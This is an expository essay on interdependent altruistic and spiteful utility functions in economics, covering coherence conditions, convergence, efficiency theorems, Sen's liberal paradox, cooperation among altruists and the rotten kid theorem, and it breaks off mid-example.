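Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol each give the other two a weight of 0.4. Any pair alone has a determinant of 1 − 0.16 = 0.84. The three together contain three loops of two people, each with a product of 0.16, and two loops of three people, one in each direction, each with a product of 0.064. The determinant is 1 − 0.48 − 0.128 = 0.392, so the condition holds. If each person has a private utility of 10, each person's total utility is 50, since 10 + 0.8 × 50 = 50.

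Three people can form an incoherent group even if every pair among them is coherent. With weights of 0.6, each pair still passes, with a determinant of 1 − 0.36 = 0.64, but the determinant for all three is 1 − 1.08 − 0.432 = −0.512. The equations then give each person a total utility of −50, and any extra private utility lowers it further.

*Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions* (Bergstrom 1999) uses the theory of dominant-diagonal matrices, which gives an easier test. The matrix I − A has a dominant diagonal if we can choose a unit for each person's utility so that the sizes of the weights in every row add up to less than one. In the example, each row adds up to 0.8 for the first group and 1.2 for the second, so the first group passes without a change of units and the second fails whatever units we choose. Bergstrom also extends the theory to infinitely many people, which a model of endless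 generations requires, and builds on work by Hori and Kanaya and by Kimball on altruism that runs both ways. If the weights are fixed and none is negative, the Hawkins–Simon condition, a dominant diagonal and convergence of the series are equivalent.

Altruism can cause trouble only when it forms a loop. Heifetz and colleagues give an example with three people, two of whom care about each other while the third cares about just one of them. Suppose Bob and Carol are the pair, with weights of 0.5 and 0.4 and private utilities of 10 and 6, so their total utilities are 16.25 and 12.5, as before. Alice cares about Bob, but neither Bob nor Carol cares about her. She can give Bob a weight of 3 or 300, and her total utility is still well defined because his doesn't depend on hers.

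### Adding spite

When some weights are negative, these conditions no longer coincide. Heifetz and colleagues still require all the determinants to be positive, which makes the matrix a P-matrix, but they apply this requirement to spite as well as altruism. For two people, the condition is ab < 1. This limits how strongly they can love or hate each other, but if one loves and the other hates, the weights can be any size.

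The condition can also be interpreted in terms of mistaken beliefs. Suppose that, starting from the solution, people's beliefs about each other's utilities change in some arbitrary way. If the matrix is a P-matrix, then for at least one person whose supposed utility changed, actual utility will change by less than supposed or in the opposite direction. For instance, if everyone is supposed to have gained, at least one person's equation gives a smaller gain than supposed. The condition fails with two weights of 2, because a supposed gain of one unit each would produce an actual gain of two units each, and the mistake would reinforce itself.

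Suppose Alice hates Bob with a weight of −3 and he loves her with a weight of 2. Her private utility is 10 and his is 1. The product of the weights is −6, so the P-matrix condition holds, and the formula gives Alice a total utility of (10 − 3)/7 = 1 and Bob (1 + 20)/7 = 3. The totals also change in the right direction, unlike those of the overdevoted couple. If Alice's private utility rises by 7, her total rises by 1 and Bob's by 2.

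But the couple will not find this solution by reacting to each other. Suppose Alice thinks that Bob's utility is 3.1 when it is really 3. Her utility drops to 0.7, which lowers his to 2.4. Hers then rises to 2.8, which raises his to 6.6. In the next round, hers falls to −9.8 and his to −18.6. The error in Bob's utility starts at 0.1, and each round multiplies it by −6. Heifetz and colleagues note that this happens whenever ab is below −1. An early version of their paper called the P-matrix condition "non-explosive". A revision in January 2026 calls it "non-reinforcing", which fits this couple better because their errors do explode.

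The explosion happens because Alice and Bob adjust too much in each round. If each moves only a tenth of the way towards their new utility per round, their errors die out and they settle at 1 and 3, as they would with any fraction below two sevenths. Slower adjustment doesn't help the couple with two weights of 2, because each person's rise still justifies a larger rise in the other. For two people with fixed weights, the P-matrix condition separates these cases exactly, since sufficiently gradual adjustment converges if ab is below one and fails if it is above one.

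| Alice's weight | Bob's weight | Product | Exactly one solution? | P-matrix? | Do full adjustments converge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | ¼ | 0.5 | yes | yes | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | no | no | no |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | yes | no | no |
| −2 | −2 | 4 | yes | no | no |
| −3 | 2 | −6 | yes | yes | no |

### Weights that change

Alice may care more about Bob when he is miserable than when he is thriving, so the weight she gives his utility would depend on how well he is doing. We can then replace the fixed weight with a slope, which measures how much a small rise in his total utility would raise hers at a particular point.

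Simon and colleagues use the implicit function theorem for this case, which gives conditions for solving equations near a known solution. Suppose two total utilities satisfy the equations at some outcome. If the product of the two slopes there is not one, then the private utilities uniquely determine the total utilities near that outcome. With more people, the determinant of I − A must be nonzero. This condition is weak, and if it fails, some tiny change in the weights will make it hold.

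The theorem also guarantees very little, because it assumes a solution exists and applies only near it. The couple with square roots meet its condition at the happy solution, where the product of the slopes is ¼, although they have another solution at zero. The couple with two weights of 2 also meet it, since their product is 4, not 1. Simon and colleagues therefore add that the product should not exceed one, and they think violations are unlikely in practice because decision analysts normally make the weights in each equation add up to one. But the product of the weights is the same in any units, so this convention doesn't just set the scale; it excludes the excessively devoted couple by assumption.

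Two altruists can also lack a solution even if every slope stays below one. Heifetz and colleagues construct a pair whose slopes are always between zero and one, but who have no solution at one particular outcome. There, when Bob's utility is positive, Alice's must equal Bob's plus a small amount that shrinks as his utility grows. If his utility is 2, the amount is about 0.135, and if it is 5, the amount is about 0.007. Bob's utility must exceed Alice's according to the same rule, and another formula has the same effect when utilities are negative. Each utility must therefore be higher than the other, which is impossible, and repeatedly adjusting each to the other raises both forever, by smaller and smaller amounts. Hori showed in 2001 that altruists always have a solution if the Hawkins–Simon condition holds by a fixed margin everywhere, or if it merely holds and their utilities can't grow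 beyond some limit.

### A process or a definition?

The downward spiral is a process that unfolds over time. Bergstrom's *Love and Spaghetti, The Opportunity Cost of Virtue* (1989) describes a setting in which this kind of process could occur. Romeo and Juliet enjoy spaghetti and care about each other's happiness. Each has a gauge of happiness on the belly, called a hedonimeter, which is visible through their thin clothes. When Romeo eats, Juliet sees his gauge rise. Hers rises in response, he sees that, and his rises again.

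If total utility is a feeling like this, the regress is a real process, and it matters whether it settles down. Heifetz and colleagues consider people who slightly misjudge how well the others are doing and keep revising their estimates. We can reasonably want these mistakes to fade, since otherwise the smallest misunderstanding would lead people away from the solution. Nobody has to calculate an infinite series for this to happen, because Alice can respond to how cheerful Bob looks without knowing why he is cheerful, or even that Carol exists.

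But a utility function in economics is usually a ranking, which involves no process over time. The two equations define Alice's ranking partly by Bob's and his partly by hers. Such circular definitions can be harmless. If Alice's age is 20 years plus half of Bob's, and Bob's is 20 years plus half of Alice's, then both are 40, and no series of adjustments is needed to make this true. Simon and colleagues take this view of the couple at dinner. They compare their method to solving directly for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by deviating alone, instead of following a long sequence of responses to responses.

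According to Ray and Vohra, Paul Samuelson noted in 1981 that people could go on to care about each other's second-level utility, and so on through higher levels. He stopped at the second level because, if the process converges, everybody's utility ends up as a function of the first-level utilities anyway.

The choice between these views matters little in practice for altruists with fixed weights, because round-by-round adjustment reaches exactly the solutions that respond in the right direction. Spite makes the choice matter. The couple with weights of −3 and 2 have definite rankings, but if their utilities are feelings that respond fully and at once, they will never reach the state the formula describes.

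### Should we expect real people to meet the condition?

Ray and Vohra think coherence is defensible when people really do respond to each other's well-being, though not always, since such people may have several possible states or none that is stable. They are more sceptical when a modeller starts with observed payoffs and looks for utility functions to fit. Under mild conditions, almost any strategic situation can be written as if each player cared only about their own action and the others' payoffs. This includes the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Ray and Vohra prove that any such version of the dilemma must either be incoherent or contain sudden jumps in utility. So if interdependent utilities fit some behaviour, that is no evidence that they are coherent.

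Among people who care about each other, coherence becomes harder to achieve as the group grows. If everybody gives everybody else the same weight, that weight must be below 1 for a couple, below 1/2 for three people, below 1/3 for four and below 1/99 for a hundred. A family of three with weights of 0.4 is therefore coherent, but it would become incoherent if a fourth member joined and all the weights were still 0.4.

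This condition is less restrictive than it sounds, because a weight on total utility already includes a lot of indirect concern. In the family of three with weights of 0.4, each person's total utility is about 2.14 times their own private utility plus 1.43 times that of each of the others, so they value a unit of another member's private utility at two thirds of a unit of their own. In a family of four with weights of 0.3, the figure is three quarters. As the weights approach the limit, the figure approaches one for a group of any size. So if the members of a group all give one another the same positive weight, the condition requires only that everyone value their own private utility more than anybody else's, which is probably true of most families and nearly all groups of friends.

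A model in which people give positive weight to their own private utility and to each other's total utility can't represent every couple with consistent preferences. Suppose Alice and Bob would each give up almost two units of private utility so that the other could have one more. We can write her preferences as v₁ + 2v₂ and his as v₂ + 2v₁, where v₁ is her private utility and v₂ is his. Each would rather the other had the last slice of cake, and both rankings are definite. But if we rewrite her preferences using Bob's total utility, they become U₁ = −3v₁ + 2U₂, with a negative weight on her own private utility. The weight is negative because Bob cares so much about her having the cake. If she eats it and his total utility stays the same, his private utility must have fallen, and that loss matters more to her than the cake.

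## Does it change behaviour to care about another's caring?

Caring about another's caring doesn't change behaviour in a couple with fixed weights. In the reduced form of Alice's total utility, (v₁ + av₂)/(1 − ab), Bob's weight on her, b, appears only in the denominator. In a coherent system the denominator is positive and the same for every outcome, so Alice ranks outcomes by v₁ + av₂ however much or little Bob cares about her.

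Many people would expect b to matter. If Bob enjoys Alice's good fortune, she seems to have an extra reason to keep things for herself. She does, but she also has an extra reason to give, and the two grow at the same rate. Here Alice's weight on Bob is 0.5:

| Bob's weight on Alice | What a unit of her own private utility adds to her total | What a unit of Bob's adds to her total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
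| 0.4 | 1.25 | 0.625 |
| 0.8 | 1.67 | 0.83 |

In every row, she will give up at most half a unit so that Bob can have one. At that rate, the exchange leaves her total utility unchanged. Bob cares about her total utility, so he has nothing to react to, and the strength of his concern for her makes no difference.

The argument fails if Bob cares only about Alice's private utility while she cares about his total. With b at 0.4, the half unit she gives up lowers his total by 0.2, so the exchange raises it by 0.8 instead of 1. That gain is worth only 0.4 to her, less than the half unit she would lose, so she refuses. Her weight on his private utility, relative to her own, is a/(1 + ab), or about 0.42, and it falls further the more he cares about her.

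Bob's concern can still matter in ways the formula leaves out. It affects what he does, and so what Alice can expect from him. She may also love him more because he loves her, in which case a depends on b.

### Friends of friends

With a third person, other people's caring does change what Alice chooses. Alice paid for Carol's school trip because she gives Bob a weight of ½ and he gives Carol a weight of ½, so Carol's private utility has a weight of ¼ for Alice. If Carol also cares about her father, with a weight of 0.8, a benefit to either of them raises the other's total utility, which in turn raises their own. Bob's total utility becomes (v₂ + 0.5v₃)/0.6, where v₃ is Carol's private utility. Alice's weight on Bob's private utility rises from 0.5 to 0.83, and her weight on Carol's from 0.25 to 0.42. Alice becomes more generous to both because Carol loves Bob, even if Alice has never met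 Carol.

The reasoning for the couple extends to any coherent group with fixed weights. Alice's ranking depends on how much the others care about one another, but never on how much they care about her total utility. Simon and colleagues call it a provocative trait of such models that one person's value can depend on another's even when the two never interact.

Concern fades quickly along a chain. If every link has a weight of ½, Alice gives Carol's best friend a weight of ⅛, and that friend's brother 1/16. But the weights from separate chains add up. If Alice has four friends, gives each a weight of ½, and each of them gives the same stranger a weight of ½, the stranger's weight is 4 × ¼ = 1. Alice would then value a unit for the stranger as highly as a unit for herself, and twice as highly as a unit for any of her friends. Few people feel this way about a stranger their friends care about,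 which suggests that real weights are smaller, or that people don't take on all of their friends' concerns.

Hostility passes from person to person in the same way. If Bob gives his rival Dave a weight of −½, Alice's weight on Dave is −¼, although Dave has done nothing to her. A direct goodwill of ¼ towards Dave would cancel this and leave her indifferent to him. If Alice instead dislikes Bob, with a weight of −½, her weight on his daughter becomes −¼. Two negative weights multiply to a positive one, so Alice will wish Dave well, but only because his success annoys Bob.

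Concern can also pass through an organisation. Simon and colleagues model eight volunteers who care about their group but not directly about one another. Each gives a weight of 0.75 to their own private utility and 0.25 to the group's overall success. Their private utility falls as they spend more time promoting the group's next activity. The group's success depends mostly on the promotion, with a weight of 0.6, and partly on how well off the volunteers are, with a weight of 0.05 for each. It follows that each volunteer values another's private utility 1/73 as much as their own. If all must put in the same time, they prefer to spend 1% of their waking hours on it, or about an hour a week. If they didn't care about the group, they would spend none.

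The eight volunteers always do the same thing, so they behave like one person and the group behaves like a second. The result for couples therefore applies. If the group's success no longer depended on their well-being, and the weight on promotion stayed at 0.6, the volunteers would still choose 1%.

### What choices can reveal

Suppose an observer learns that Alice gives Bob's private utility a weight of ½ and Carol's a weight of ¼. Alice may care about Carol only because Bob does, or she may care about Carol directly while Bob cares about nobody. Alice's choices are the same either way. The observer could tell the two cases apart by looking at what Bob does for Carol, or at how Alice behaves after Bob and Carol quarrel. If the quarrel leaves Bob indifferent to Carol, Alice's weight on Carol falls to zero in the first case and stays at ¼ in the second, unless the quarrel also changes Alice's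 own feelings.

Even if we observe everyone's choices, we cannot distinguish between some systems of interdependent utility functions. Bergstrom identified the changes to such a system that leave everyone's preferences over allocations unchanged. The simplest is to change the unit of one person's total utility and adjust everyone's weights on it to match.

Choices can, however, rule out nested altruism altogether. *Non‐paternalistic Altruism and Utility Interdependence* (Hori, 2001) characterises the preferences that nested altruism can produce, and a Japanese version, *利他性と効用相互依存* (堀), sets out the argument. The argument starts from a definition close to Green's. If Alice is a non-paternalistic altruist, and two allocations give her the same consumption but everybody else prefers the second, she prefers the second too.

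The Alice who cared only about Bob's private utility fails this test. She bought him a crate of beer, although he and Carol would both have preferred the school trip, which would have cost her no more. Economists usually call such preferences non-paternalistic, which is correct if Bob is selfish. But if he cares about Carol, the outcome that gives him the most private utility may not be the one he ranks highest.

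For fixed weights, Hori recovers people's weights on total utilities by writing their weights on private utilities as a matrix and inverting it. The entries of the inverse yield the weights on total utilities. For the Alice who bought beer, this gives a weight of ½ on Bob's total utility and −¼ on Carol's. The negative weight cancels the concern for Carol that comes with Bob's total utility, and doesn't mean that Alice has anything against Carol. In a chain like this one, nested altruism without ill will can produce Alice's preferences only if her weight on Carol's private utility is at least her weight on Bob's times his weight on Carol's.

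With two people, the only limit on the weights is that their product must be below one. If it isn't, the two can't agree on a division because each wants the other to have more, a result Bergstrom (1971) found puzzling in *Interrelated Consumer Preference and Voluntary Exchange*. Suppose Alice and Bob share six loaves, private utility is the logarithm of one's own loaves, and each gives the other's private utility a weight of 2. Each wants to keep two loaves and see the other have four. One of them always has more than two, so someone always wants to give bread away, and the giving never stops. With weights of ½, each wants to keep four, so neither wants to give any away as long as both have at least two.

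Hori shows that in this two-person example, the gifts can always settle if the preferences are ones that nested altruism can produce. For any number of people, a settled pattern of gifts exists if their preferences have that form and also meet a standard condition that rules out preferring extremes to mixtures. So a high degree of nested altruism does not by itself explain why a couple would sincerely keep pressing the last slice of cake on each other.

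### The choice of scale

All of this takes as given the numbers that stand for other people's well-being. Dziewulski and Woźny object to such numbers because two scales for the same ranking can lead an altruist to different choices. They conclude that when a parent cares about a child, the formula for turning the child's ranking into numbers matters as much as the rule for combining those numbers with the parent's own interests. In their examples, an option's number is the share of all options that the child ranks no higher than it. This fixes the scale, but makes it depend on how many options there are. The worse of two options scores ½, while the worst of ten scores 1/10. Suppose a parent gains 0.7 from the child's least favourite option and nothing from any other, and adds the child's score to that gain. If there are only two options, the parent chooses the child's least favourite, by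 1.2 to 1. If eight more options are ranked between those two, the parent chooses the child's favourite, by 1 to 0.8.

Nested altruism adds a further difficulty because changing how much someone cares can also change the scale of their overall value. In an example from Simon and colleagues, a couple dining together must choose how spicy their food will be, from 0 to 1. He likes spice, though each increase adds less to his enjoyment than the one before, and she likes mild food. He gives a weight of 0.2 to his own enjoyment and 0.8 to her overall value, while she gives 0.5 to her own enjoyment and 0.5 to his overall value. Solving the equations gives an ideal spiciness of about 0.06 for him and 0.01 for her.

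Now suppose she stops caring about him. If her weight on her own enjoyment stays at one half, his ideal is still 0.06, as the result for couples requires. But Simon and colleagues make each person's weights add up to one, so her weight on her own enjoyment doubles and his ideal falls to about 0.016. He then yields more to a selfish partner than to a loving one. Her preferences are the same in both calculations, since all she wants is mild food, and only the size of her utility numbers differs. Simon and colleagues warn that rescaling one function alone changes the results, and that the weights have to change with it.

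Concern can change his behaviour more when it is multiplied rather than added. In another version of the example, her overall value is her own enjoyment multiplied by his overall value. His ideal rises to 0.25 because bland food gives him almost no enjoyment, which makes her pleasure in it count for almost nothing as well.

### Private or total utility?

Bell and Keeney (2009), in *Altruistic Utility Functions for Joint Decisions*, want people to keep their personal preferences separate from their altruistic ones. In their example, Joan and Dan are choosing between a Brazilian, a French and a Thai restaurant. Each tries to please the other and guesses that the other would like French best and Thai least. Joan suggests French and Dan agrees, thinking she wants it. Over dinner they discover that both would have preferred Thai.

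The story is a good argument for asking people what they would like for themselves before asking what they would like for each other. Joan and Dan chose badly because each was wrong about the other's tastes. They could have made the same mistake if each had cared only about the other's private utility, so the story doesn't show that Joan should ignore Dan's concern for her.

Bell and Keeney's objection that total utilities count benefits twice has little force for a couple, since the inflation is the same for every outcome. It has more force once Carol is involved. Suppose Alice says she gives Carol a weight of ¼. If that weight already allows for Bob's love of his daughter, adding another ¼ through Bob counts Carol twice. If it covers only Alice's direct concern, leaving out Bob's concern counts Carol too little. Simon and colleagues reply by showing that the equations can be solved directly,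 which removes the endless calculation but doesn't settle which of the two Alice meant.

They favour total utility because Bob's private utility is only a proxy for his well-being, and an altruist has no reason to restrict where that well-being comes from. They admit that total utility has no natural measure. To find the weights, they would ask a husband whether he would cut his weekend leisure from four hours to two if that raised his wife's overall value from its lowest possible level to its highest. This trade may be impossible, because if she cares about his leisure and both of them could have had a free weekend, her overall value can't be at its highest while he has only two hours.

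Bell and Keeney's form avoids that problem. Alice can say how much she would give up for Bob's dinner and how much for Carol's trip, without anyone solving equations. That is usually enough for a single decision among people who know one another well. But her answers hold only while the relationships stay the same. If Bob remarries and comes to love a stepson, Alice's old answers don't cover the boy, whereas with the nested form we can calculate his weight once we know how much Bob cares about him.

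## Are people who care about each other better off?

Mutual concern can rescue two people from a trap that selfish people can't escape, but they may need a lot of it. In a prisoner's dilemma, Alice and Bob each decide whether to cooperate or defect. Each has a private utility of 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Selfish players both defect, because defecting pays more whatever the other does. If each gives the other's private utility a weight of a, Alice's total utility becomes:

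| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 3 + 3a | 5a |
| Alice defects | 5 | 1 + a |

Against a cooperator, Alice does at least as well by cooperating if 3 + 3a ≥ 5, which means a ≥ 2/3. Against a defector, she does at least as well by cooperating if 5a ≥ 1 + a, which means a ≥ 1/4. Both players still defect when a is below 1/4, and both cooperate when a is above 2/3.

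At weights between 1/4 and 2/3, each wants to do the opposite of the other. With a weight of 1/2, Alice defects if Bob cooperates, since she gains 2 and his loss of 3 counts as 1.5 to her. She cooperates if he defects, since by defecting she would gain 1 and his loss of 4 would count as 2. They can settle into a pattern in which one always cooperates and the other always defects, with private utilities of 0 and 5, but the game doesn't determine who does which. If they can't coordinate, each may cooperate at random two thirds of the time. Each one's total utility then averages 3.83, compared with 4.5 if both always cooperated.

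The thresholds are the same if Alice and Bob care about each other's total utility with a weight below one, because with fixed weights each of them ranks outcomes the same way in either case.

### When free choice is efficient

Ray and Vohra prove a theorem that sounds far more optimistic. They consider people whose utilities depend only on their own actions and on other people's utilities, so Bob's actions can affect Alice only by making Bob better or worse off. Every Nash equilibrium is Pareto optimal in total utility if each person's utility responds continuously to the others' and the system is coherent, both as a whole and for any subgroup when everyone else's utilities are held fixed.

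The simplest case is a couple with fixed weights, each choosing how much to exercise. Heifetz and colleagues point out that each then has a dominant strategy of maximizing their own private utility. If they love each other, departing from this strategy hurts both.

Suppose instead that they dislike each other, with weights of −½. Each would enjoy seeing the other's health ruined, but they can't both gain from a deal in which both stop exercising. Alice would gain only if half of Bob's loss exceeded her own, and Bob would gain only if half of her loss exceeded his, and these can't both be true. Stronger hatred does permit such deals. In Bergstrom's example, two people gained by destroying most of their property. Each initially disliked the other having a little more four times as much as they liked having a little more themselves.

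The general proof works by contradiction. Suppose Alice and Bob love each other and are at an equilibrium with a total utility of 10 each, but another pair of actions would give them 12 each. Because they are at an equilibrium, Alice can't gain by switching to her new action alone. Ray and Vohra show that, in a coherent system, her new action would then give her at most 10 if Bob's utility stayed at 10, and the same holds for Bob. If both take the new actions and their utilities start at 10 and adjust to each other, neither can rise, and a fall in one can only lower the other. Their utilities therefore settle at a solution no higher than 10 each. But 12 each is also a solution for the same actions, which contradicts the assumption that the system is coherent, because a coherent system has only one solution for each pair of actions.

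If the two hate each other, their utilities may zigzag instead of falling together, but a graph leads to the same contradiction. The graph has Alice's utility on the horizontal axis and Bob's on the vertical, with the new actions held fixed. One curve shows Alice's utility for each level of Bob's, and another shows Bob's for each level of Alice's. They cross where both people have a utility of 12. From there, Alice's curve passes to the left of the old equilibrium and continues to the bottom of the graph, while Bob's passes below the old equilibrium and continues to the left-hand side. The curves must therefore cross again, whichever way they slope, so the theorem covers hate as well as love, and even a person who loves a neighbour when he is poor and hates him when he is rich.

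With three or more people, there may be no second crossing, so Ray and Vohra instead remove people from the group while holding fixed the utilities of those who have left. If the theorem failed for the group, a similar failure would appear in a smaller group, and eventually in a group of one, which is impossible because a person alone would already have chosen the better action. This argument works only if every subgroup is coherent. Ray and Vohra construct a coherent trio that contains an incoherent pair and has an inefficient equilibrium.

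Coherence cannot be dropped either. Suppose Hatfield and McCoy hate each other so much that each gains twice as much from the other's whiskey as he loses from his own. In equilibrium neither drinks and both have a utility of zero, although each would have a utility of one third if both drank a full glass. Heifetz and colleagues prove a version of the theorem that replaces coherence with the P-matrix condition, so it covers the couple with weights of 2 and ¼ in any units.

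The theorem doesn't require anyone to have feelings, so Ray and Vohra can apply it to firms deciding whether to industrialise. The firms affect one another only through profits, which add to national income and so raise demand for the other firms' goods. The equilibrium is efficient, though one might expect no firm to industrialise because each is waiting for the rest.

Efficiency still doesn't mean that caring has made anyone better off. In one of Ray and Vohra's examples, two people each get a private utility of 1.5 from their best actions. If each gives the other's total utility a weight of ½, both totals are 3, and if the weights are −½, both totals are 1. Both outcomes are Pareto optimal and involve the same actions, so caring doubles the utility numbers from 1.5 to 3 without changing how either person lives.

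Behaviour can change if an action alters how strongly someone cares. Heifetz and colleagues give an example in which one person's spite grows with her own activity, as it might if she walks past a hated neighbour's house. She sets her activity at about a quarter, although half would be best for her if she ignored him. The equilibrium is still Pareto optimal.

### Why the prisoner's dilemma is different

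In the prisoner's dilemma, Bob's defection takes something from Alice directly, and she would lose it even if defecting gave him no pleasure. Any effect of the weights she and Bob place on each other's utility is in addition to this direct loss.

We can still write the game in terms of each player's own action and the other's utility. A cooperator gets 3 when the other player has 3, and 0 when the other has 5. A defector gets 5 when the other has 0, and 1 when the other has 1. If we interpret these numbers as feelings, they describe intense envy, although the original players were merely selfish. If we connect the points with straight lines, a defector loses four units for each unit the other gains. The product of two such slopes is 16, so the system is incoherent. By the theorem, curved lines don't help. Ray and Vohra do find a coherent version of a similar dilemma, but it needs a defector's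 utility to fall to zero as the other's rises to 3, then jump to 3 as soon as the other's exceeds 3.

### Liberty and the Pareto principle

*The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) uses the example of a prude and a man who would enjoy forcing *Lady Chatterley's Lover* on him to show that personal liberty can conflict with unanimous preference. The conflict also depends on the prude's preference, described on the economics website Econlib, to read the book himself rather than let the other man have it if somebody has to read it.

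If each man controls his own reading, society must rank "nobody reads it" above "the prude reads it", because the prude prefers that, and "the other man reads it" above "nobody reads it", because the other man prefers that. But both men prefer "the prude reads it" to "the other man reads it", so every outcome loses to another one. Sen showed more generally that no rule can respect both a minimum of individual liberty and unanimous preferences for every possible set of individual preferences.

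Ray and Vohra's theorem shows that the conflict disappears if people mind only how well off others are and the system is coherent. Each person can then do as they like, and the result will be Pareto optimal. Suppose the two men merely disliked each other. Both would welcome making the prude read the book instead of the other man only if each man's pleasure at the other's loss outweighed his own loss. As with the couple who might have stopped exercising, this can't happen if the product of the two weights is below one.

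Ray and Vohra acknowledge that this doesn't refute Sen. His rule has to work for all preferences, including those of a prude who objects to what another man reads, regardless of how much that man enjoys it. Green uses a similar restriction to reconcile Mill's liberal principle with the Pareto test. In both results, the conflict comes from people's opinions about how others should live, and many people have such opinions.

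### When caring backfires

Kenneth Corts showed in 2006, with an example of two students, that mutual concern can create a bad equilibrium where selfish people would have none. An invented case of the same kind is a course graded on a curve. Studying together works best, and a student who idles while the other studies fails. The private utilities are as follows, with Alice's first:

| | Bob studies | Bob idles |
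|---|---|---|
| Alice studies | 4, 4 | 3, 0 |
| Alice idles | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |

Selfish students both study, since each does better by studying, whatever the other does. Now suppose each gives the other's private utility a weight of a. If Bob idles, Alice's total utility is 3 from studying and 2 + 2a from idling, so she will idle if a is at least ½. Studying alone would raise her private utility by one unit but lower Bob's by two, and with a weight that high she cares too much about him to do it. He reasons the same way about her. They could still both study, and both would much prefer that, but if each expects the other to idle, both will idle.

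More altruism doesn't stop Alice and Bob from both idling. Even if each cared as much about the other as about themselves, Alice would get 4 from idling alongside Bob and only 3 from studying alone.

Alger and Weibull (2017), in *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists*, describe another case in which altruism can't get a group out of a bad outcome. Members of a group choose between two conventions. Each person gets 3 for every other person who uses the same convention if it is the better one, and 2 if it is the worse one. If everyone uses the worse one, a person who switches alone gets nothing and makes everyone else worse off, so an altruist has even less reason to switch than an egoist. Alger and Weibull contrast altruists with moralists, who give some weight to what they would get if everyone acted as they do. A moralist will switch alone if that weight exceeds 2/3.

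Altruists are also easy to exploit. *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered* (Bernheim and Stark 1988) argues that this can lead family members to act in ways that leave them all worse off. Someone who expects loving relatives to support him in old age may save too little, a version of the Samaritan's dilemma. His relatives may respond with a wasteful precaution. More generally, the paper argues, an altruist may take undesirable actions to discourage later exploitation.

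### The trouble with punishment

Bernheim and Stark's other argument is about agreements that people keep because they fear the consequences of breaking them. An altruist is less tempted to cheat, since cheating hurts someone she cares about. But she is also reluctant to punish, and her punishments hurt less, because two altruists who have fallen out still treat each other fairly well.

Alger and Weibull rework one of Bernheim and Stark's models, which we can picture as sharing bread and butter. In each round, Alice has a loaf and Bob a pat of butter, and each decides what share to keep, up to 99%. Alice's private utility is the fourth root of her share of the bread times her share of the butter, so she needs some of each, and so does Bob. The best agreement is to split everything evenly. If anyone breaks it, both go back for good to keeping as much as they want. The total utilities per round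 are:

| | Selfish players | Weight of 1/9 on the other |
|---|---|---|
| Both share evenly | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Cheating while the other shares | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| After the agreement breaks down | 0.32 | 0.61 |

Altruism reduces the gain from cheating from 0.13 to 0.09, but it reduces the loss in each later round proportionally more, from 0.39 to 0.18. The agreement holds only if the discount factor, the weight a player gives to the next round relative to the present one, is at least the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. That minimum is about 0.25 for the selfish pair and 0.33 for the altruists, so a slightly altruistic couple has to be more patient than a selfish one. (Alger and Weibull put the increase in this minimum at 40%, but their formula gives about a third.)

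Nakao (2008), in *Can Altruism Hinder Cooperation?*, finds that altruism's effect on cooperation depends on how quickly the giver's loss rises with the size of the gift. In Nakao's model, two people give each other gifts. Suppose each weighs the other's benefit one ninth as much as their own. If the giver's loss is the square of the gift's size, they will still give 11% of the ideal amount after a betrayal. If it is the fourth power, small gifts take so little from the giver that they will still give 48%, which makes the punishment for betrayal mild. In the first case, more altruism always makes cooperation easier to sustain. In the second, cooperation is hardest for moderately altruistic people, who no longer punish effectively but can still gain by cheating.

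Nakao cites two studies of group lending, in which borrowers rely on one another to repay. One attributes the failure of a German lending scheme in nineteenth-century Ireland partly to close ties that weakened threats against defaulters. The other finds lower repayment among closely connected borrowers in Thailand. Both fit the argument, but close neighbours differ from strangers in many ways besides altruism, and may, for instance, find it easier to cover for one another.

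The same problem arises if Alice and Bob play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Suppose each threatens to defect forever after the other's first defection. Selfish players need a discount factor of at least 1/2 to keep cooperating, while players with a weight of 0.2 need only 0.37. But once the weight passes 1/4, the threat is not credible, because neither player would want to defect against a defector. Alger and Weibull conclude that cooperation then fails however patient the players are, until the weight reaches 2/3 and they cooperate without a threat.

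That conclusion is too strong because it rests on only one kind of threat. With a weight of ½, the victim of a betrayal can defect forever while the offender keeps cooperating. Both will go along with this because each prefers to do the opposite of what the other does. The offender then gets 2.5 per round instead of 4.5, which is enough to deter cheating if the discount factor is at least 0.2. Moderately altruistic players can therefore cooperate with less patience than selfish ones, as long as the victim is willing to exploit the offender's kindness.

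### Sharing a limited supply

Heifetz and colleagues show that outcomes can also be inefficient when people compete for the same goods. Romeo and Juliet each start with one plate of spaghetti and some money, and a person's private utility from spaghetti is the square root of the amount eaten. Romeo gives Juliet's total utility a weight of 2, and she gives his a weight of ¼. The product of these weights is ½, so their feelings are coherent. In a competitive market, each shops only for themselves and takes what the other eats as given, so each ends up with one plate. Leaving out money, Romeo's total utility is then 6 and Juliet's is 2.5. Both would be better off if he had 0.3 plates and she had 1.7, which would raise his total utility to about 6.3 and hers to about 2.9.

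Romeo could fix this by giving Juliet some of his spaghetti, but people who only buy and sell for themselves don't give gifts. Gifts don't always solve the problem either, since the two donors each waited for the other to help a third person. Heifetz and colleagues attribute this kind of inefficiency to people's actions directly affecting one another, either through the rules of the game or through a limit on what they can consume together.

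A coherent group reaches a Pareto optimum under the same assumption, that its members affect one another only through how well off they are. The other cases violate this assumption because Bob's defection takes something from Alice directly, her studying lowers his grade, and the butter he keeps is butter she can't eat. In these cases altruism may help or hurt, depending on the payoffs. But the assumption also excludes most of what people do for those they love. If Alice can affect Bob only through her own utility, she can help him only by making herself better off, not by cooking him dinner, lending him money or looking after him when he is ill.

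## Will a selfish child act for the good of a generous family?

A parent who shares out money can give even a selfish child a reason to look after the rest of the family. Becker (1974) argued in *A Theory of Social Interactions* that if one member cares enough about the others to give money to each of them, every member will act to maximize the family's total income. He called this the rotten kid theorem.

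Suppose Bob has an income of 100 and two selfish children, Carol and Tom, with 20 each. Bob wants all three to have the same amount to spend, so he gives each child 26.67 and everyone ends up with 46.67. He would want this if, for example, each person's private utility equaled their money and he ranked outcomes by the product of the three utilities. Carol then gets a chance to gain 5 by costing Tom 10.

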